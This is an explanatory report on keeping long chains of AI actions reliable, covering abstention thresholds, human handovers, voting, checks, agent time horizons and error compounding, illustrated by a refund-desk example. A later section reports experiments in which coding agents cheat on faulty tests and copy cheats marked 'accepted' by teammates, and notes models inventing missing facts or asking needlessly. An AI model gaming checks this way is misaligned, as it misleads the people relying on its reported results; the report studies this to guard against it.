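HG-DAgger also learns a threshold from the person. The car's policy is an ensemble of networks, and the method measures doubt by how much they disagree. It records the doubt each time the person takes over and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained car had a collision about every 1,650 metres when it started in situations where doubt was below the threshold, and about every 130 metres when doubt was above it. Kelly and colleagues left the use of the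 threshold for automatic handovers to later work.

The method needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly. A refund company could not have a clerk watch every case, and it would save nothing if it did.

### Showing the plan with the question

When the robots in Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), *ASKDAGGER*, are unsure, they show the person what they plan to do. The person can approve the plan or give the right action instead, and can also say which command the wrong plan would have fulfilled. If a robot should insert a red bolt but plans to pick up a yellow one, its plan becomes an example of how to handle a command about yellow bolts.

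The user chooses a target, such as asking about 90% of wrong plans, and the threshold adjusts to meet it. The robot carries out the other 10% of wrong plans without asking. (Luijkx and colleagues call these false negatives because they count each question as a positive.) The robot only finds out whether a plan was right if it asks, so most of its evidence comes from doubtful cases. It therefore asks some questions at random and uses the answers it has to estimate how often it was right when it didn't ask.

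In a test with handwritten digits, the system asked for help on 89.9% of its wrong answers when the target was 90%. Without the estimates for cases where it didn't ask, it asked for help on only 62.8%. A refund company would have the same problem if it set its threshold using only the cases that clerks had reviewed.

The system asked many needless questions to reach the target. The reported figures imply that during training it also asked for help on roughly 45% of the steps where its answer was right. Even so, a target of 90% is low for a long chain. If 5% of the plans are wrong and the robot acts on a tenth of those, it acts wrongly on 0.5% of steps, and about 9.5% of twenty-step chains contain a mistake.

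Luijkx and colleagues also used the method on a robot arm that inserted coloured bolts into a model engine. Over 150 demonstrations, the arm and the person together kept a high success rate while the arm was still learning. Later in training, the person mostly approved its plans. In simulated tasks, the method needed significantly fewer full demonstrations than earlier methods that don't use the robot's plan.

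### Choosing what to ask for

A robot may be unsure because the instruction is unclear or because it can't do the task, and these need different kinds of help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that distinguishes between them. It works as follows:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten possible sequences of actions, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each.
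2. A language model describes the predicted results in words.
3. Another language model estimates how likely each result is to be what the user wants. It also gives a probability to "none of the above".
4. A conformal threshold removes the unlikely options.

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question such as "left or right?". If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct its movements, and learns from the correction. KnowNo, the earlier robot that asked for help, was designed on the assumption that it could carry out any plan it chose.

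Yuan and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. Half of the instructions were ambiguous.

| Success rate | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| A language model picks the action and never asks | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
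| The robot can ask questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Questions helped most when the instruction was ambiguous, adding 15 percentage points in both tasks. When the instruction was clear, they added only 5 points, or one trial out of 20. Corrections helped with a different problem, because the arm learned from them how to make movements it could not make before.

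A person controlled the arm for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for a method that requests help whenever an ensemble's predictions differ. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. An ensemble's predictions can differ when there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so that method may request help when nothing is wrong. The comparison is rough because it counts a spoken answer as a single step of control, though answering probably takes longer, and leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching.

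The language model's probabilities were too confident at first, but they improved when Yuan and colleagues had it list what the user might mean before judging the actions. For example, "my dominant-hand side" could mean left or right. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the robot ask about nearly everything. The system also depends on accurate predictions and descriptions, because its guarantee covers only the choice between them.

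The refund software could use the same distinction. If a customer asks for the money on "my other card", the software can ask which card they mean. If the right action is to phone the courier, which the software can't do, a clerk has to take over the step.

### What frequent questions cost

In the engine task, approving a plan took the person 3.7 seconds on average, and giving the right action took 7.0 seconds. The arm needed about 25 seconds to carry out an action, so the answers took up little of the total time. Refund software acts almost instantly, so it would spend most of the time waiting for clerks, who would also have to read the file before answering.

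Showing the clerk the proposed action makes answering faster, but it also lets the clerk approve without looking, which is more tempting when most proposals are right. The better imitator from the earlier 500-step example proposes a wrong action on only 1% of steps. It asks the clerk about 98% of those steps and 5% of the rest, so about five of every six proposals the clerk sees are right.

With clerks who never make mistakes, 9.5% of chains contain an error. If the clerks approve one request in ten without looking, the error rate rises from 0.02% to about 0.12% of steps, and 45% of chains contain an error. Setting the software to abstain more often hardly helps. Even if it referred every wrong proposal to the clerks, they would still approve a tenth of them, and 39% of chains would contain an error.

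This problem can grow as the software improves, because wrong proposals become rarer and a clerk has less reason to expect one. The company could measure it by mixing in some proposals that it knows are wrong, if approving them has no real effect. It could also hide the software's proposal on important steps, such as payments, and ask the clerk to choose an action herself. In the engine task, giving an action took about twice as long as approving one, so the company would probably do this only for those steps.

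Luijkx and colleagues say studies with participants are still needed to find out how tiring their method is. Their timings come from a 45-minute recording of one experiment, which can't show how carefully a person would answer after a week of questions.

### Handing the step to a slower process

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposes a fallback that doesn't need a person at every hard step. The system uses the answer from a single call to a model if a calibrated estimate of that answer's accuracy is high enough. Otherwise it breaks the question into easier ones, calls the same model on each and combines the answers, using at most n calls.

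For example, a model that can't reliably multiply 384 by 19 in one call could work out 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 and add the results. If it is still unsure about 84 × 19, it can split that again. This is a small version of Ought's experiments, with a model in place of the human workers.

The scheme can save a lot of computation. If the slow process uses 20 calls and the system needs it for 10% of questions, the average is 3 calls per question. But the slow process must also be more accurate than a single call, and more calls mean more chances of error. Suppose the model answers 80% of the hard questions correctly in one call. If the slow process splits each hard question into 20 smaller ones and needs every answer to be right, it succeeds 82% of the time when the model is 99% accurate on each smaller question, and 98% of the time when the model is 99.9% accurate. So splitting a question is worthwhile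 only if the pieces are far easier than the whole.

Evans and colleagues proposed this as a project for others and reported no results. They recommended comparing it with systems that use the same amount of computation on every question, since a clever rule for choosing the amount might not be worth the trouble.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) report results for a related system in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. The system passes a question from a small language model to a larger one, and then to a human expert if necessary. To measure confidence, it asks a model whether the answer is correct and compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". It then uses 100 past answers to correct this confidence score and estimate how uncertain the corrected score is.

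In one study, a model of 1 billion parameters and one of 8 billion were tested on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The most useful finding was that the larger model should check the smaller one's answers. Checking takes little computation because the model writes a single word, whereas answering requires a page of reasoning. On easy school science questions, this gave about 118% more accuracy per unit of extra cost than moving every question to the larger model. On harder school questions, the gain was 38%. Having the small model check its own answers gave no clear gain.

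The cascade showed no clear gain on medical questions either, whichever model did the checking. A cascade needs good confidence scores to select which questions to pass on, and the scores were poor on those subjects. In a further test, on three of the four sets, the full system with a human expert had a lower combined penalty for errors, computation and abstentions than either model with an expert. The exception was one of the medical sets.

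Two features would need to change for a long chain. First, the system asks the expert when the confidence score itself is uncertain, so it can still use an answer from the larger model that is clearly only 30% likely to be right. Second, the test set the penalty for an abstention at a tenth of the penalty for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 90% under Chow's rule. Even the easier steps of a long chain usually need a much higher threshold.

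The system also adjusts its thresholds using only the questions it passed to the expert. Luijkx and colleagues' result with handwritten digits suggests the system should check some of its confident answers too.

### Why automating 90% of the actions is not enough

Stuhlmüller pointed out in a 2018 talk that automating 90% of the actions doesn't make an exponentially large task feasible. Suppose every question splits into two for thirty levels. The tree then contains about 2.1 billion questions. If each takes one action, automating 90% of them still leaves about 215 million for people.

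A tenfold reduction in work offsets little more than three levels of such a tree, since each level doubles the work. In the tree where each worker has a hundred assistants, it offsets half a level. Automating 99.9% of the actions offsets ten levels in the first tree and one and a half in the second.

The result is very different if the software can answer a whole question without splitting it, because all the questions below it then disappear. Suppose the software answers 90% of questions directly and splits the other 10% in two. Each question leads to an average of 0.2 new ones, so the expected total is at most

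$$1+0.2+0.2^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.2}=1.25$$

This stays the same however many levels the tree could have. In general, the total stays bounded if the share of questions the software splits, multiplied by the number of pieces per question, is below 1. With a hundred pieces, the software has to answer more than 99% of questions directly. The calculation assumes that smaller questions are no more likely to need splitting than larger ones.

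Evans and colleagues' training method is meant to achieve this kind of saving. The slow process answers a set of questions, and the model then learns to give the same answers in one call. The slow process can then use this faster model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

It doesn't always work, because a single call can't generally reproduce the result of an exponentially large tree. Evans and colleagues note that a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct examples. An approximation can still be very useful. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, learned to judge chess positions well without searching every possible continuation. But an approximation makes mistakes, so the system still has to identify which questions it can answer directly.

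### Sampling again and voting

A system can also ask the same model again and compare the answers. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the system takes the majority of three. The majority is wrong if two or three answers are wrong, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree. The error rate is then at most

$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3$$

With e = 1%, this is about 0.03%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one error falls from 99.996% to 26%. With five answers, it falls to about 1%.

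A more efficient rule is to keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead. Let p be the probability of the right answer on each vote, and suppose there is only one wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes. Any particular sequence of this kind has probability

$$p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$$

Now swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins instead, and the new sequence has probability

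$$p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$$

The second probability is always ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, however long the sequence is. The same must therefore be true of the total chances of winning, which gives

$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

When p is well above one half, raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p = 99%.

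| Lead required | Error rate per step | At least one error in 1,000 steps | At least one error in 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 2 votes | 0.01% | 9.7% | Almost 100% |
| 3 votes | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 64% |
| 4 votes | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The average number of votes is about k/(2p − 1), which is little more than k when the model is usually right. Requiring a lead of four votes therefore takes only about four times as much computation as a single answer.

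The improvement from voting depends on errors being independent. Suppose the model is always wrong on 1% of steps and always right on the rest. Its average error rate is the same 1%, but voting doesn't lower it, because all the votes on the bad steps agree. If the right answer has only a 40% chance on some step and one wrong answer has the other 60%, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the wrong one 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead raises that percentage.

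Samples are likely to share an error when its cause is in the context or the training. If the software learned the old thirty-day return window and the file doesn't mention the new one, every sample will use the old rule. Voting also fails at cliff tokens that a model chooses with near certainty, because resampling from the same point would nearly always repeat the mistake.

### A million steps without an error

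*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, advanced language models nearly always failed with more than about six disks when they wrote out the whole solution.

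The new system, MAKER, makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns the next move and the new position, both of which go into the next request.

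MAKER abstains by throwing away any answer that is too long or has the wrong format and sampling another. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In long answers, the model had often made an early mistake and then repeated the same reasoning about it.

For each move, MAKER kept sampling until one answer led by three votes. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning, and made every move correctly.

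The run took at least three million calls to the model, but a small share of the moves needed more than three votes. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead increases slowly. They chose the model by comparing price and accuracy. A more advanced model would have cost more even if it had made no errors.

Voting also costs less when steps are small. If each request covers many moves, two answers agree only if they match on every move. With an accuracy of 99% per move, the formula implies that asking for 500 moves at a time would cost over a hundred times as much as asking for one.

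Errors were mostly but not completely independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially before the system discarded badly formatted answers. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate but removed many of these shared errors.

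One move needed 18 votes. The model kept misreading which disk was at the top of a peg, so it chose to move disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top. In the sample answers, it then wrote the new position in two different ways. MAKER required exact matches, so it split the votes for the same wrong move between two answers. If the wrong answers had matched, the right answer might have taken longer to win.

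### Whether voting works on open-ended tasks

MAKER succeeded because the task suited it unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a correct strategy, so it only had to follow it. Each move had one right answer, the position contained everything the model needed, and the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. They could measure accuracy in advance because they knew the correct move at every step. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, so the result matters only as a test of long chains.

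Most work doesn't come divided into steps. Somebody has to divide it, and a bad division can ruin the result even if every step is correct. Two good letters to a customer will almost never match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that model could also be wrong. Some questions also have no clearly right answer for the votes to converge on.

Meyerson and colleagues began to address the first problem by letting the model split the task itself and vote on how to split it. This version solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to split it into steps, so these results provide little evidence about less mechanical work.

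At the refund desk, voting should work well for reading an order date or checking an amount. It would be less reliable for deciding whether a kettle is faulty or merely unwanted, since the same model may accept the same kind of complaint every time. The company could also have the software abstain when the votes disagree, for example by passing the step to a clerk if no answer leads by three after ten votes. That rule would catch unstable answers but miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

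### Checking and undoing

A check that works differently from the model can catch errors that voting misses. In MAKER's hardest step, the wrong move put a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER checked that an answer listed each of the 20 disks exactly once, but it didn't check that the move was legal. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected that move no matter how many votes it had. A legality check would not catch every error, since moving the smallest disk in the wrong direction is legal.

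The refund company can add similar rules. A program can block any refund that is larger than the price paid or goes to an account the customer hasn't used before. It can also compare the delivery date with the current return window, which would catch every use of the outdated thirty-day rule. But no simple rule can verify whether a customer's complaint is true.

Checks are most useful while the company can still undo the action. Suppose the software makes a wrong payment in 0.2% of refunds, and a second check finds 90% of those. If payments leave immediately, the company learns of these errors only after the money is gone. If payments leave the next morning, the company can cancel the wrong ones it finds, and only 0.02% of refunds end in a wrong payment. This delays every customer's refund by a day, so the company might hold back only the large payments.

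Undoing a mistake also means removing the entries it left in the file. If the software wrongly marks a kettle as faulty, cancelling the payment leaves that note in place, and the software may treat it as a clerk's judgement at the next step. If the company saved a copy of the file before each action, it could restore the version from before the mistake. The software could then try the step again or pass it to a clerk, who would not have to work out which entries to trust.

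## What language-model agents do over long chains

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program, and reads the result before choosing the next. Most measurements of how well agents do long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not by how many steps the agent takes.

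METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, although the agent usually finishes much sooner.

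METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand refunds would count as one short task done a thousand times. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The refund company therefore can't use an agent's horizon on these tasks to determine how long a case its software could handle.

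### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant chance of failure in each minute of human task time could explain METR's first results. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, as in the earlier arithmetic for chains, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks.

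Ord suggested that this may be because a long task consists of many smaller ones, all of which have to succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

The evidence for a constant failure rate was informal. Ord drew curves based on one over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, although they had one adjustable number instead of two. A constant failure rate also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, that would be 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

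If the rule holds, high reliability is possible only on very short tasks. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. The 50% horizon was doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's newer data, which would shorten the delay to about two years.

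People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may be better than agents at repairing mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that the results combine people of different ability, which would produce a similar curve.

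### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

$$P(\text{success})=\exp\left(-(t/s)^k\right)$$

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k is below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced models, and about 0.37 for people.

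This convinced Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling rate means higher success on very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a constant rate. Success on short tasks is lower, because more of the failures come early.

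The table applies both rules to a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's data.

| Chance of success required | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 80% | 95 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4.3 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | a third of a second |

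The last rows are extrapolations, and a third of a second isn't a meaningful length for a task. Hamilton found that METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as the one with k, but in Ord's comparison METR's curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that needs 99.9% reliability at each step therefore can't tell from a 50% horizon whether an agent meets that standard.

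A k below 1 also doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall failure rate appear to fall even if the rate is constant within every task, as in the earlier example of easy and hard chains.

METR's data suggest that an agent's reliability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting across repeated attempts won't help with the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

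*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the curve appears to show a falling rate, the rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks differ.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Suppose the failure rate within a task is constant. An agent that does a one-hour task twice then has as many chances to fail as one that does a two-hour task once, so both runs succeed about as often as a single two-hour run. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is more dangerous than the first, and doing the short task twice is safer. In general, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that a single run of length

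$$2^{1/k}\,t$$

succeeds. The rule also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because both runs are of the same task.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older set of results, the estimates pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, nine of the ten most capable models showed the same pattern in the main analysis. But none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, so the finding may depend on how METR estimated times for the other tasks.

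The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues. Nobody can check this last assumption with METR's data, because the data never include the same task at two lengths. The estimates would look the same if longer tasks were harder per minute.

Task difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chance of failure per minute also can't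 be constant between 2 and 30 minutes, because the longer tasks in that range are barely harder than the shorter ones.

It is still unknown whether an agent that has worked correctly for an hour is less likely to make an error in the next hour, so the refund company shouldn't lower its threshold for later steps on that assumption.

### Horizons in 2026

METR's tests are now almost too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but the latest models could already do most of the new set. In May, when METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

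The figures for individual models are uncertain even below that limit. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

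An agent's 80% horizon depends on whether it is based on the agent's chance of success on a typical task or its average chance over all tasks of the same length. Moss separates the two by allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The average falls more gradually as tasks get longer, because it includes unusually easy and unusually hard ones. The average therefore gives a shorter 80% horizon, and Zhao reports that the two horizons differ by a factor of about ten. A company that can't tell in advance which cases are hard should use the average.

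Agents may also do worse at real work than in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real research tasks are messier and that agents complete much shorter ones than the forecasts suggest. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. Naam is a commentator arguing against those forecasts, and the figures aren't directly comparable because tasks inside a company differ from METR's.

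### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact or carried out a good plan badly. METR's results don't separate these causes. Sinha and colleagues designed a test that measures only execution.

In one test, a model got a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, it got one or more of those words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. It didn't have to make a plan or recall anything from its training. To separate new mistakes from old ones, the test counted each turn's addition as correct if it was right given the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

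Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. The earlier arithmetic predicts this effect.

Accuracy per turn may have fallen during the task because models can lose track of information in long contexts. Sinha and colleagues tested another explanation, that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, making some records entirely correct and putting errors into others, then compared accuracy at the same later turn. With context length held constant, the models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so it is more likely to produce a wrong sum after a record full of them.

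Larger models also became less accurate after a record full of errors. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, avoided this problem. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate after such a record as after a clean one. Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it affects how many errors a chain contains but not the chance that it contains any. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, 63% of chains contain an error, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5.

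MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, avoided the problem by starting a new request for every move, so the model never saw a long record of its own answers. The refund software could do the same for steps that need only a few facts from the file. A new request wouldn't help if one of those facts was wrong because of an earlier mistake, such as marking a working kettle as faulty.

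### How wrong actions spread between agents

Companies increasingly run several agents that read one another's work. Suppose ten copies of the refund software share a log of closed cases, and a program accepts any case with a photograph attached. If one copy attaches a picture from the shop's catalogue to a case that has no photograph, the program accepts the case, and the other nine copies can see in the log that the method worked.

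Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study the spread of reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check without doing the work properly. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special code to get past a test and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could abort or submit a correct program that failed the test. An agent cheated if its program gave the wrong answer that the test expected.

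Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence, which told the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents that received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without it.

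Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The records came from the agents' own teams, so Vaid had not assigned which agents saw a cheat. Vaid therefore also tested several models on planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats.

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
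|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. These results may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

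An agent that cheats shows other agents how to cheat and signals that cheating is allowed. The method alone has some effect. When single agents saw the cheating code without being told where it came from, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who didn't see it. Changing only the label on a teammate's cheat also had a large effect. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that was recorded as accepted, compared with 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

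Catching the cheats was only a partial remedy. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that read them still cheated. Deleting them from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test that.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. Warnings written as a note in the record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

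To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept the share to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

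Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that 32% baseline. In the large networks, where no work had carried an "accepted" label, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

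All the tasks were programming problems with a fault that made them impossible to solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore don't measure how often such a chain would start in ordinary use, but they show that errors by agents who share a record are far from independent. For example, ten agents who vote on a refund after reading the same log may provide little more protection than one.

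For the refund company, the simplest protection is to require more than an automatic check before marking a case "accepted". Vaid suggests applying the label only after a case passes tests that the agents can't see. The company could also keep unreviewed cases out of the shared log, so that one copy's mistake doesn't become an example for the others.

### Whether models stop when they should

Abstention tests use questions that a model shouldn't answer. The largest, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others left out necessary information, rested on a false assumption, asked for a subjective judgement or depended on outdated facts.

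Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, reducing abstention by 24% on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, where developers train that reasoning directly. Carefully written instructions increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that they didn't fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

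Reasoning therefore has mixed effects. In Sinha and colleagues' test, where every step had a right answer, thinking protected models from their own earlier errors. But a refund case with a missing order number has no right answer until somebody supplies the number. A model trained to work until it reaches a result may invent a plausible number and then carry out each later step correctly based on it.

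The model may have the information it needs to decide when to stop. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A designer with access to the model's internal state could train a separate detector for unsolvable problems, much as Davidov and colleagues trained one to estimate whether an answer would be right.

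These tests use single questions, while Vaid's experiments are closer to an agent's work because each agent had tools, a rule and an explicit way to stop. Passing the faulty test was always wrong, so the share of agents that cheated is a false-positive rate. For gpt-5.6-luna, that rate was 7% when the agent worked alone, 44% when it also knew that passing code would be accepted, and 96% when it saw one cheat that had been accepted. In all three situations, the instructions told the agent when to abort.

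Suppose an agent does series of 100 tasks, and 5% of the tasks contain a fault of this kind. About 30% of the series will contain at least one cheat if the agent cheats on 7% of the faulty tasks, and more than 99% will if it cheats on 96% of them. A false-positive rate the company measured on the agent alone would be of little use once the agent joined a team.

In one of Vaid's experiments, a note in the record saying that the test was known to be faulty helped some models more than others. With the note, 44% of gpt-4.1 agents copied the cheat, compared with 86% without it. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share was 32% instead of 61%, but for gpt-5.6-luna it was still 81%, down from 95%. Adding "ask if anything is missing" to the instructions for the refund company's software might also help some models more than others.

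An agent that always stopped would do perfectly on both unanswerable questions and faulty tests, so neither can measure how often a model stops without cause. At the refund desk, that agent would ask for an order number already in the file. To measure needless asking, the company would need pairs of cases that differ only in whether they contain the necessary fact. The software should continue when the fact is there and ask when it is missing.

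## How to test a system that may abstain

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 matched pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing name or a record that conflicts with another. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and declines the faulty one, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 agents passed 59.5% of the pairs.

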